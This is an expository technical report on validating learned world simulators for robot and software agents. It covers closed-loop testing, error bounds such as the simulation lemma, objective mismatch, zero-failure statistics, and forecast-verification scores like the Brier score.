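# Validating learned world simulators used to train and test AI agents

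## What learned simulators are and what it means to validate one

A learned simulator, often called a world model in the literature, is a model trained on recorded data to predict what happens next, given the situation so far and an agent's action. The data might be hours of robot video, driving logs, or records of requests to a piece of software and its replies. This differs from a conventional simulator, which runs on equations and rules written by engineers. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Developers now use learned simulators in place of the real world to train and test robots, driverless cars and software agents built on language models. Validating a learned simulator means finding out whether it is accurate enough for its intended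 use.

### The loop, with a cup and a box

An example is a robot arm at a table with the instruction to put a cup in a box. The arm and its control software are the agent. Many times a minute, the agent receives an observation, which consists of camera pictures and joint-angle readings. An observation is only a partial view of the state, the complete description of the scene, which includes things no camera records, such as the cup's weight. The agent then chooses an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres forward or closing the fingers. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. The scene changes, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats until the cup is in the box or time runs out. The sequence of steps in one such run is a rollout.

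Suppose a rollout scores 1 if the cup ends in the box and 0 if it does not. The average score of policy $\pi$ over many real rollouts is its success rate, $J(\pi)$. Its average score over rollouts in the learned simulator is $\hat{J}(\pi)$. Much of validation is determining how far $\hat{J}$ can differ from $J$, and for which policies.

The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) tested fixed policies this way in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, using a version of Veo, Google's video generator, that the team had trained further on robot recordings. Each test began with a written instruction and one starting picture from each of the robot's four cameras. The policy computed about a second of arm movement. Instead of moving a real arm, the team gave the current pictures and the planned arm positions to the video model, which generated the pictures the cameras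 would have recorded. The policy used these pictures to compute its next movement, and the cycle repeated for eight simulated seconds. People then watched the video and marked it a success or a failure.

Training adds a step in which the scores change the policy. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, describe a robot simulator that supports this. They trained it on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. It generates 10.1 frames a second and keeps a scene coherent for up to 105 seconds. They improved a policy inside it using group relative policy optimisation, a method that Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) set out in full in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. The method runs several attempts at the same task and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average from each score, divides the result by the group's spread, and adjusts the policy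 to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. It then repeats the process with the changed policy.

That last step changes the effect that simulator errors can have. Suppose simulated cups stick to the gripper a little too well. A fixed policy tested there will score somewhat too high, but a policy trained there can learn to depend on the sticking and then drop real cups. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a simulator good enough for ranking policies may be unsafe for optimising them. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) counts it as an achievement that one learned model can be used both to train a policy and to audit it. This is convenient, but an audit in the simulator with sticky cups will pass a policy that relies on the sticking.

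### Open loop, closed loop, and other actions

There are two ways to test a learned simulator against a recording or a robot. An open-loop test replays a fixed list of actions, such as the arm movements from a real run, and compares the generated video with the real one. A closed-loop test lets the policy react to what the simulator generates. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, a position paper that includes a large survey, observe that many world models look strong in open-loop tests but degrade sharply in closed-loop ones. For example, if a generated cup drifts a centimetre to the left, replayed arm movements don't change, but a live policy reaches left after the cup. The simulator must then continue from an image and a movement that may not appear in its training data.

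A model can also match recordings closely but be wrong about actions that nobody took. Recordings by skilled operators mostly show cups being picked up, so a model can predict them well by generating a smooth, successful grasp whatever the gripper does. Yu and colleagues express the problem in the notation of causal inference. Predicting a recording requires $P(\text{future} \mid \text{history})$, while judging a policy requires $P(\text{future} \mid \text{history}, do(\text{actions}))$, the distribution of futures when someone sets the actions from outside. The two distributions match only under certain conditions, chiefly that the data cover the actions in question and that nothing unrecorded influenced both the operator's choices and what followed. These conditions generally fail when a developer trains a model on videos of people and has to infer the actions from the images.

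### Three families

Most work so far has been on simulators for robots and cars. Some, such as Veo and PrimeSim, generate video. Others predict a latent state, a compact list of numbers that summarises the scene but that people can't inspect directly. Wang and colleagues note that video can be inspected but uses model capacity on texture and lighting, while a latent model reduces the computation needed for planning but hides the structure that would show whether its physics is plausible. Think2Drive, a driving planner, was trained inside a latent world model. The Waymo World Model, from the driverless-taxi company, is also in this family. Simulators vary greatly in size. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that one person could gather the data for a task in about six hours, some 600 episodes of 200 steps each, and that the model for grasping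 a mug takes up 176 megabytes.

In the second family, a language model simulates software or the person using it. The agent's action is a request to a tool, such as a flight search, and the observation is the text that comes back. The simulator in *ParaAgent* (2026) first uses fixed rules to check that the requested tool exists and that the request is well formed. A language model trained on 241,949 real request-and-response pairs then writes the reply, and the simulator stores replies to avoid generating the same one twice. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses one small language model to simulate both the tools and the user.

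Learned weather models differ from other learned simulators because no agent acts on them, so on a strict definition they are hardly world models. Such a model takes an estimate of the present atmosphere, predicts the atmosphere some hours later, and then repeats the process from its own prediction. This report includes weather models because forecasts can be checked against outcomes every day, and meteorologists have done this systematically for longer than anyone else. The phrase "verification of predictions" goes back to a paper of 1884. Most of that work concerns forecasts made by people or by physical equations, but the methods also apply to learned models because they need only a forecast and an outcome. However, weather forecasting provides no experience of a policy that steers the simulation toward its weak spots.

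### Why anyone bothers

Testing on real robots is slow. Someone must reset the scene, watch the arm and keep the hardware available, and *DeltaWorld* (2026) adds that it is hard to give two policies exactly the same starting conditions. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) calls evaluation the primary bottleneck on progress in robot policies. Simulated tests can run in parallel, start from the same image each time, and damage nothing. Testing software agents has different obstacles. *ParaAgent* cites the cost and instability of live services and the risk to privacy.

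Some robot tests are too dangerous to run in the real world. The Gemini Robotics Team wanted to know whether a policy would leave broken glass on the floor or put plastic on a stove, but setting up such scenes endangers the robot and people nearby. A conventional physics simulator avoids this danger, but someone has to model every object, soft objects and people are hard to model accurately, and matching the simulator's images to real ones can take months.

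The team still had to run more than 1,600 trials on real robots to check its video model. Testing on this scale is worthwhile only if users then apply the simulator to many questions that the trials did not already answer. The more those questions differ from what the trials tested, the less evidence the trials provide that the simulator's answers are right.

### Verification, validation, and a clash of vocabularies

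Engineers and meteorologists use the same word for different things. In NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), verification means determining how far a simulation complies with its own specifications. Validation means determining how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". To a meteorologist, verification is the comparison of forecasts with what then happened; the World Meteorological Organization defines it in nearly those words. A forecaster who verifies is therefore doing something close to what an engineer calls validating. Wilson, in *Is there a difference between "verification" and "validation"?*, keeps "validation" for checks on the method behind a forecast, which brings the two vocabularies no closer. The plain words below follow the engineers, and "forecast verification" always means the meteorologists' practice. ("Calibration"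 is another trap. NASA uses it for tuning a model's parameters; among forecasters it means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.)

Verification, in the engineering sense, can establish little about a learned simulator. A team can confirm that its training code runs as designed, but the specification doesn't define what a cup does when the gripper opens, so the team must rely almost entirely on validation. In the handbook to its standard, NASA (2026) asks assessors to test an AI model on data independent of the training data, and to give evidence that the training data cover abnormal as well as normal circumstances. NASA concedes that evaluation may be difficult or impossible where the training data are secret.

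Validation also needs something to compare the simulator with. NASA's standard calls this the referent and allows it to be the real system, a similar system or a more faithful simulation. Here it usually means a reference environment. The choice of referent affects what a result shows. Davies and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between success rates in PrimeSim and in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. This is strong evidence that PrimeSim agrees with LIBERO, but only indirect evidence that it agrees with a real table.

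The intended use has to be stated from the start. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a decision. A dry-season forecast of clear skies over the Sahara has high quality but little value. Yu and colleagues want developers to declare a "decision contract" that states the tasks, the kinds of policy, the form of the actions, the length of the runs and the decision the simulator is to support. A contract for the cup might cover ranking policies that use gripper commands to place rigid cups in open boxes, in runs of eight seconds. Evidence gathered under that contract would not support claims about pouring hot tea.

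### Four uses

People want to base four kinds of decisions on learned simulators: ranking policies, estimating a success rate, finding dangerous failures, and training.

Ranking policies is the least demanding use of a simulator. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 40 per cent of real attempts, and in 50, 35 and 20 per cent of simulated ones. The correlation is perfect, and a team using the simulator to decide which policy to keep would choose correctly. But without correction, the same simulator is useless for estimating success rates, since it puts the best policy 30 points too low. The Gemini Robotics Team found a similar pattern with Veo, which ranked eight policies accurately but predicted success rates below the real ones. Anyone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to release needs an accurate estimate of its success rate, which a simulator can fail to provide even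 when it ranks policies well.

A search for dangerous failures can tolerate false alarms, because a team can check each one. The Gemini team generated scenes containing hazards, ran policies in them, and then reproduced examples of the unsafe behaviour on real robots. A failure confirmed by such a check is solid evidence about the policy even if the simulator is mediocre. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because a simulator trained mostly on uneventful recordings may be unable to generate the accident, and a clean result would then reflect a gap in the data.

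Training makes the most awkward demand, since the simulator must stay reliable in every situation the optimiser leads the policy into, including ones no earlier policy reached. Yet training can tolerate some errors of detail. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* gives the example of an agent learning to use a weather search. Whether the simulated reply for Seattle matches the actual weather matters less than whether the agent learns to pick the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. An invented temperature does no harm there but would ruin an estimate of how often the agent tells its users the truth, so the four uses cannot be ranked from easy to hard.

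### The ladder from L0 to L7

Yu and colleagues sort the evidence that developers offer for world models into eight levels. The table adds cup examples to illustrate their scheme.

| Level | What it tests | For the cup and the box |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Visual plausibility | Does the video look real? |
| L1 | Prediction of logged futures | Does it match the rest of a recording kept out of training? |
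| L2 | Semantic alignment | Is the arm working on the cup, as the instruction said? |
| L3 | Physical plausibility | Does the cup stay solid, and fall when nothing holds it? |
| L4 | Response to actions | If the gripper closes too early, does the cup stay on the table? |
| L5 | Reward and outcome | Does the simulated run end in success when the real one does? |
| L6 | Policy evaluation and ranking | Do policies score, or at least rank, as they do on the real arm? |
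| L7 | Usefulness for optimisation and planning | Does a policy improved with the simulator do better on the real arm? |

The paper cautions that "ladder" is a simplification, because the order mixes several partly independent axes: the quality of the generated video versus the quality of the decisions it supports, passive prediction versus predicting the effects of chosen actions, open loop versus closed loop, and fixed policies versus policies under optimisation. A model also need not pass the levels in order. For example, a latent model that produces no images can fail L0 completely and still be useful at L7.

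World models that do well at the lower levels do not always do well at the upper ones. Yu and colleagues cite WorldArena, a benchmark that scores world models on sixteen measures of video quality and also on practical uses such as evaluating policies. The two sets of scores rank the models differently. At L7, it is hard to tell what caused a success, because the optimiser, the scoring of the runs and the choice of data all contribute to it. No level covers finding dangerous failures, although Yu and colleagues include safety testing among the uses a developer might declare.

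The authors judged roughly forty works most likely to make claims about decisions. Among these, the most common evidence was L1 and L7, and many works reported only those two. About a dozen tested the ranking of fixed policies. Essentially none measured how much an optimised policy's score in the simulator differs from its performance in reality, which is the measurement that would reveal the sticky cups.

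## Theory: how small simulator errors become wrong conclusions about an agent

A simulator can be almost right at every step and still be badly wrong about whether a run succeeds, because a run has many steps and each starts where the last one ended. For a fixed policy, a short argument using only basic probability gives the worst case.

### Two runs side by side

Given a state and an action, reality and the simulator each have a probability distribution over the next state. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose a cup can either stay in the gripper or fall. If it stays with probability 0.998 in reality and 0.999 in the simulator, the distance is 0.001. If the two distributions are drawn as overlapping histograms, the area they share is one minus this distance. Let $d$ be the largest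 such distance over all states and actions.

Now imagine running the policy in reality and in the simulator from the same starting state, with the random draws linked so that the two runs agree as often as possible. Probabilists call this a coupling. It is a device for the proof, and nobody has to carry it out. As long as the runs are in the same state, the policy picks the same action in both. The next states then agree with probability at least $1-d$, because the two distributions share at least that much area. After $H$ steps, the runs are still together with probability at least $(1-d)^H$. Runs that never part end the same way, so only runs that part can make the success rates differ:

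$$|J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)| \le 1-(1-d)^H$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same expression by tracking how much the real and simulated distributions over states still overlap after each step. (Its error measure is twice $d$.) Older proofs add up the errors from each step, which gives $Hd$. The two results are close for short runs. With $d = 0.001$ and 2,000 steps, however, adding gives a limit of 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The overlap argument gives about 0.86.

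If $d = 0.001$ and $H = 200$ (20 seconds at ten steps a second), the bound is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 0.18. The error reaches this bound if the real cup slips with probability 0.001 at each step and the simulated cup never slips. A policy that must carry the cup for 200 steps then succeeds every time in the simulator and 82 per cent of the time in reality. Someone who checked the simulator one step at a time would find it right in 999 cases out of 1,000.

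How much an error of up to 18 points matters depends on the decision. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80 per cent of real runs and another in 40 per cent. In the simulator, the better policy must score at least 62 per cent and the worse one at most 58, so given enough runs the simulator will rank them correctly. It could misrank policies that succeed in 80 and 60 per cent of real runs, because the two errors can add up to 36 points, which is more than the 20-point gap between the policies.

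The bound is too loose to help with rare failures. A policy that fails once in 1,000 real runs might fail in 18 per cent of simulated ones, which would at least prompt someone to investigate. It would be worse if a policy with no simulated failures failed in 18 per cent of real runs, which the bound also allows, because the simulation would give no sign of a problem. Reducing the bound to 1 in 1,000 over 200 steps would require $d$ to be about 0.000005, and even then the possible error would be as large as the failure rate being measured.

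Simulators that generate video pose a further difficulty. Total variation counts a picture with one altered pixel as a different outcome, so a simulator that renders wood grain slightly too smoothly can have a $d$ close to 1 even if its cups move perfectly. A developer could define the state by object positions instead of pixels, but a policy that sees the pixels may still react to the wood grain.

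An alternative is to measure the distance between the predicted and real states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard result, crediting Asadi and colleagues (2018). If each prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$, and one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps is at most roughly $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$ when $L$ is above 1. With $L = 1.05$ and 200 steps, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre per step could grow to about 35 centimetres. If $L$ is 0.9, as it might be for a cup settling into the bottom of a box, the total error never exceeds ten times the largest one-step error. How long a simulator can be trusted therefore depends partly on the physics of the task. The drift people observe in long simulated runs is a separate, empirical question.

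### The simulation lemma

Many tasks give a reward at every step and have no fixed end. Researchers then usually discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total for policy $\pi$ starting from state $s$, and $\hat{V}^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity in the simulator. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the simulation lemma gives

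$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat{V}^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the simulator's expected reward for one step, and $d$ is defined as before. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that count, and also the largest value any policy can have. It is squared in the second term because a wrong transition leads to a wrong state, after which every reward may be wrong too.

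The lemma goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which states it differently from the form above, now in common use. Kearns and Singh were designing an agent that explores an unknown environment while building a model of it, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the agent could rely on it.

With $\gamma = 0.995$ (so about 200 steps count), $d = 0.001$ and perfect rewards, the lemma allows a value error of about 40 out of a maximum of 200. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it allows 999 out of 1,000, which makes the bound uninformative. Lobel and Parr show that the bound is loose partly because the usual proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. Their bound is about 33 out of 200 in the first case and about 500 out of 1,000 in the second, and they construct an example that reaches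 it exactly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that further gains must come from training simulators differently, not from better analysis of the same error.

Lobel and Parr also extend the result to training. In the real environment, the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the bound. This is reassuring only if the bound is small and holds for every policy, including those that exploit the simulator's errors.

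Both the coupling bound and the lemma hold only if $d$ covers every state and action, but developers usually report average error on recordings held out of training. Suppose operators lifted cups by the rim in one recorded step out of 1,000, and the simulator is completely wrong about those steps and perfect on the rest. Its average error on the recordings is 0.001, the same figure used above. But a new policy that always grasps the rim will encounter the error in every run, so the 0.18 figure is no guide to its performance.

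Kearns and Singh addressed this problem by having the agent count how often it has tried each action in each state. The agent treats a state as "known" only after trying every action there many times. Its model merges all the other states into a single state that gives no reward and has no exit, so the model cannot predict rewards in places the agent has barely seen. This works when there are few enough states to list. A video simulator never receives exactly the same picture twice, so it can't rely on such counts, and it generates plausible output even for situations where it has little data.

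Later versions of the lemma allow an average error, but only over particular states and actions. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), these are the ones that the policy under evaluation visits inside the learned model. Measuring that average would require real outcomes from situations the simulator produced, which a log seldom contains. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses error on logged data, but it adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The guarantee therefore weakens as the new policy moves away from the old one, even if the simulator matches its log perfectly.

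### Lower error, worse decisions

These bounds are only upper limits, so they don't establish whether a simulator with smaller prediction error is the better one to use. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that often it is not. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running figure called the half-cheetah. A planner used each model to choose actions, and they compared the reward it earned with the model's likelihood, meaning the probability the model had given to transitions that occurred. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states.

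The team then deliberately searched for a bad model. They started from a cart-and-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and altered only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. The search sought parameters that lowered the reward, while penalising any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The predictions changed mainly at one moment of the planned motion, where a small change sent the controller the wrong way. This search shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. The 3,400 ordinary models are better evidence of how often that happens, though both tasks are simple and the "real" systems were conventional simulations.

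Lambert and colleagues call the problem objective mismatch, because developers train the model to predict accurately but use it to obtain high reward. As a partial remedy, they gave more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing that trajectory beforehand. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many later remedies. Yu and colleagues, whose ladder of evidence appeared above, see today's reliance on video-quality scores as the same mismatch.

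*GroundedDream* (2026) compares a robot policy's success rates in learned simulators with its rates in a conventional simulator, at several stages of the policy's training. Two of the learned simulators overestimated success, especially for the weakest versions of the policy. The paper attributes this to training the simulators mainly on successful demonstrations, so that a simulator tends to keep predicting success when a policy strays from them. The error narrowed the gap in measured success rates between weaker and stronger versions, which makes it hard to tell a good policy from a mediocre one.

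If the two simulators had overrated every policy equally, the ranking would not have changed. An error that all policies share cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) builds on this by studying the relative error between policies and correcting the scores with real outcomes. The 36 points in the earlier example are therefore a pessimistic figure for ranking, because they assume that the simulator errs in opposite directions for the two policies. But shared errors can't be assumed without evidence, and in *GroundedDream* the errors were not shared.

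No limit on per-step error, however strict, can rule out every ranking mistake. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves this with a two-step task in which two actions have almost the same chance of success, and a simulator with arbitrarily small error ranks them in the wrong order. The real difference between the actions is just as small, so the mistake matters only when a decision depends on tiny differences, such as a developer's choice between failure rates of 1 and 2 in 1,000.

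### Wrong about much, right about value

The same paper also gives an opposite example. The simulator is as wrong as possible about where the final action leads, with $d = 1$, but only the first action affects the reward, so every policy has exactly the right value in the simulator. Anyone judging the simulator by the coupling bound would have wrongly rejected it.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into a definition. Let $v$ be a function that gives each state a number, such as the chance that the cup ends up in the box. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman operator takes the reward expected from one step and adds the discounted value of the state that follows:

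$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

In this expression, $A$ is the action the policy chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the expected reward, and $S'$ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if the expression gives the same result in both models for every policy, function and state. A simulator that drops the cup into the wrong corner of the box, or gets the wallpaper wrong, can still be value equivalent to the real environment if no function in the set depends on those details.

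As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify as equivalent, and if the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model does. Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly the choice of models narrows when the states and actions are few enough to list. With ten states and three actions, a transition model has 270 free numbers. Requiring equivalence for two suitably different policies and four suitably different functions leaves at most 220 free. With three such policies and ten such functions, none are free, so only one model qualifies.

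In the cup example, a simulator with no model of liquid may be equivalent for policies that keep the cup upright but useless once a policy that pours is added. Adding a function might mean scoring spills as well as success, which can expose the missing liquid even when the policies stay the same. Equivalence extends automatically to policies that, in each state, only mix the choices of policies already in the set. An old simulator is therefore safer to use on a new policy that recombines familiar behaviour than on one that does something new, as policies produced by training tend to.

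Grimm and colleagues also prove that fitting a model for maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the developer's class of models contains one. A model of limited size must make some errors, and maximizing likelihood does not favor the harmless ones. This is one possible explanation for what Lambert and colleagues measured. Value equivalence is not a ready test for a video simulator, because nobody can check equality at every state, and matching overall success rates is much weaker evidence than equivalence would be.

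### Zero failures in n runs

All the bounds so far concern exact success rates, which would take infinitely many runs to measure. A policy can get through a finite test without failing and still have a nonzero failure rate. If it fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 0.05 when $p \approx 3/n$, since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. At any higher failure rate, a test of $n$ runs would find no failures less than 5 per cent of the time.

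Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who tend to take a report of no complications to mean there is no risk. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for $n$ above 30. A robot that completes 300 runs without a failure may still have a true failure rate of 1 per cent. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 consecutive runs without one. That count is misleading if the runs share a starting scene or a camera fault, because they are then not independent.

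Three thousand real runs are expensive, while three million simulated ones may be affordable. If none of them fails, the failure rate in the simulator is below about 1 in a million. The real failure rate, however, obeys only

$$1-J(\pi)\le \frac{3}{n}+1-(1-d)^H$$

With $d = 0.001$ and $H = 200$, the right-hand side is about 0.181352, of which $3/n$ contributes only 0.000001. More runs shrink only that term. A developer who reports a very narrow confidence interval from simulated runs has precisely measured what happens in the simulator, but the interval doesn't account for the simulator's errors.

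Real trials can supply that allowance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones into a confidence interval for real performance. One simple way is to repeat each real trial in the simulator, subtract the simulated outcome from the real one, and add the average difference to the average over all the simulated runs. How much this improves the estimate depends on how often the real and simulated outcomes agree. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, and simulation and reality disagree in one trial out of ten, equally often in each direction. If there are plenty of simulated runs, each real trial then provides about as much information as two and a half real trials would without the simulator.

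The gain mostly disappears for rare failures. Even if simulation and reality agreed in all of 300 paired trials, the rule of three would still allow a disagreement rate of up to 1 per cent. Those could be the runs in which the simulated arm behaves safely and the real one breaks something.

### Confirmed, adequate, never proved

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that it is impossible in principle to establish $d$ once and for all for models of natural systems. They wrote about groundwater and geochemical models, some of them used to justify plans for storing nuclear waste. By "verification" they mean establishing that a model is true, a stronger sense than the engineers' or the meteorologists'.

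Their argument rests on the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its premises contain everything that bears on the conclusion, whereas a model of an aquifer is open. Its inputs are incompletely known, it averages over detail smaller than its grid, and the measurements used to check it depend on their own assumptions. If the model disagrees with observation, it may be unclear which assumption is wrong. Agreement is even harder to interpret, because other models could have produced the same output and two errors may have cancelled. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who stays home whenever it rains may also stay home in sunshine, so finding them at home does not prove that it is raining.

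Oreskes and colleagues still see value in testing. Observations can confirm a model to a degree, and more numerous and varied observations confirm it better. But they object to a common procedure in which modellers tune a model on half the data, test it on the other half, and tune it again when the match is poor. In their view, the second half has then become part of the tuning. They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened, in which none of the models had predicted accurately.

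Oreskes and colleagues suggest in passing that the same limits apply to "artificial intelligence models", and learned simulators fit the description well because nearly everything in them comes from tuning. When developers compare many versions on the same held-out recordings, those recordings stop being an independent test, as Oreskes and colleagues describe. Errors could also cancel out. If simulated cups stick to the gripper and simulated boxes have rims that are slightly too high, the success rate may be right, but it will be wrong for a policy that drops cups in from above.

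The main reply is that users seldom need a model to be true. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, ties validation to an intended use, as NASA's standard does, and asks modellers to state the performance criteria beforehand and validate again if the context changes. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, goes further, arguing that confirming a model is usually the wrong aim because its makers know from the start that parts of it are false. Parker would instead test the hypothesis that people who use the model in a certain way, in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve a certain purpose. On this view, errors that cancel each other out are acceptable if they reliably do so throughout that use.

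Parker shares the worry about overconfidence. A modeller who thinks the model itself has been confirmed may trust its answers to quite different questions, but testing it for a single purpose doesn't justify that trust. Sometimes a model can't be tested directly for its purpose. For example, evaluators can't wait for a reactor breach to check a model of how radioactive material spreads, so they test it on other materials in other places and have to judge how closely those cases resemble the one they care about. Parker (2024), in a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, lists the opacity of models among the obstacles to evaluation. Opacity makes the resemblance harder to judge for a neural network than for a set of equations.

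The reply answers the demand for truth, but a claim of bounded error still covers cases nobody has tried. No number of trials can prove that a value of $d$ holds for every state and action in an open system. Trials can support a smaller claim, such as a failure rate for cups and boxes drawn in the same way as the test ones, to a stated confidence, as long as the cups and boxes keep coming from the same source.

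## Scoring a simulator's predictions against what happened

Meteorologists usually test a model by comparing its forecasts with outcomes, rather than by trying to prove anything about it in general. In more than a century of making such comparisons, they have learned which ones mislead. Researchers can test a learned simulator the same way whenever its output amounts to a forecast that can be checked against reality, such as an 80 per cent chance that a given policy will get a given cup into its box.

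### Three kinds of good forecast

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three things people mean when they call a forecast good: consistency, quality and value. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. The Sahara forecast had quality but little value. A forecast can also be valuable despite low quality, as in JWGFVR's example of a detailed model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. The model would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it might be very useful to a forecaster writing a public warning. Murphy added that value may not rise steadily with quality, at least when quality is measured by a single number.

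Consistency applies to a simulator even though it has no beliefs to misreport, because its developers can change its output to improve its score, as a dishonest forecaster does. For instance, averaging twenty generated videos into one usually lowers the error per pixel, but the result contains a blur that appears in none of the twenty.

### Skill, and the forecast of no tornado

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. Finley claimed the forecasts were 95.6 to 98.6 per cent accurate over the first three months. A critic replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time.

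For this reason meteorologists report skill, the improvement over a simple baseline. If $S$ is an error score for which zero is perfect, and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the baseline's score on the same cases, then

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

The usual baselines are persistence, which assumes that nothing will change, and the long-run average, which meteorologists call climatology. For a robot, persistence means that nothing in the picture moves, which is a hard prediction to beat over a tenth of a second. The long-run average is the policy's usual success rate.

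Finley's problem recurs in robotics. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) tested two video models, its own SkeLAM and Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5, by feeding them the recorded actions from 105 real runs. People then judged whether each generated video ended in success. SkeLAM reproduced a third of the real successes and Cosmos none. The published rates imply that only 9 of the 105 real runs succeeded, so predicting failure every time would have been right in 91 per cent of cases, compared with about 89 per cent for Cosmos and 88 per cent for SkeLAM. Raw accuracy therefore ranks Cosmos above SkeLAM, even though Cosmos reproduced none of the successes.

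The paper also reports the average error in each policy's predicted success rate, which was 7.6 percentage points for Cosmos and 4.8 for SkeLAM. Predicting a success rate of zero for every policy would have given an error of about 8.6 points, so Cosmos was only slightly better than that baseline. SkeLAM beat it by more, although nine successes are little evidence of skill.

### The Brier score and its three parts

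A simulator yields a probability when someone runs it several times from the same starting picture with different random draws. If eight of ten rollouts end with the cup in the box, the forecast is 0.8. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared difference between such forecasts $p_i$ and the outcomes $o_i$, where an outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

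Zero is perfect. To find out where a score comes from, forecasters group the cases by stated probability. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ cases with forecast $p_k$, of which a fraction $\bar{o}_k$ succeed, and let $\bar{o}$ be the success rate over all the cases. Then

$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

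Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so despite its name, a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals the score a forecaster would get by always predicting the overall success rate.

Suppose a simulator gives 50 real attempts a success probability of 0.8 and another 50 a probability of 0.2. Thirty of the first group and 10 of the second succeed. The 0.2 forecasts match the observed rate and the 0.8 forecasts are 0.2 too high, so reliability is half of $0.2^2$, or 0.02. The overall success rate is 0.4 and each group's rate differs from it by 0.2, so resolution is $0.2^2$, or 0.04. Uncertainty is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. The Brier score is $0.02-0.04+0.24=0.22$, and the skill over the base rate is $1-0.22/0.24$, or about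 8 per cent.

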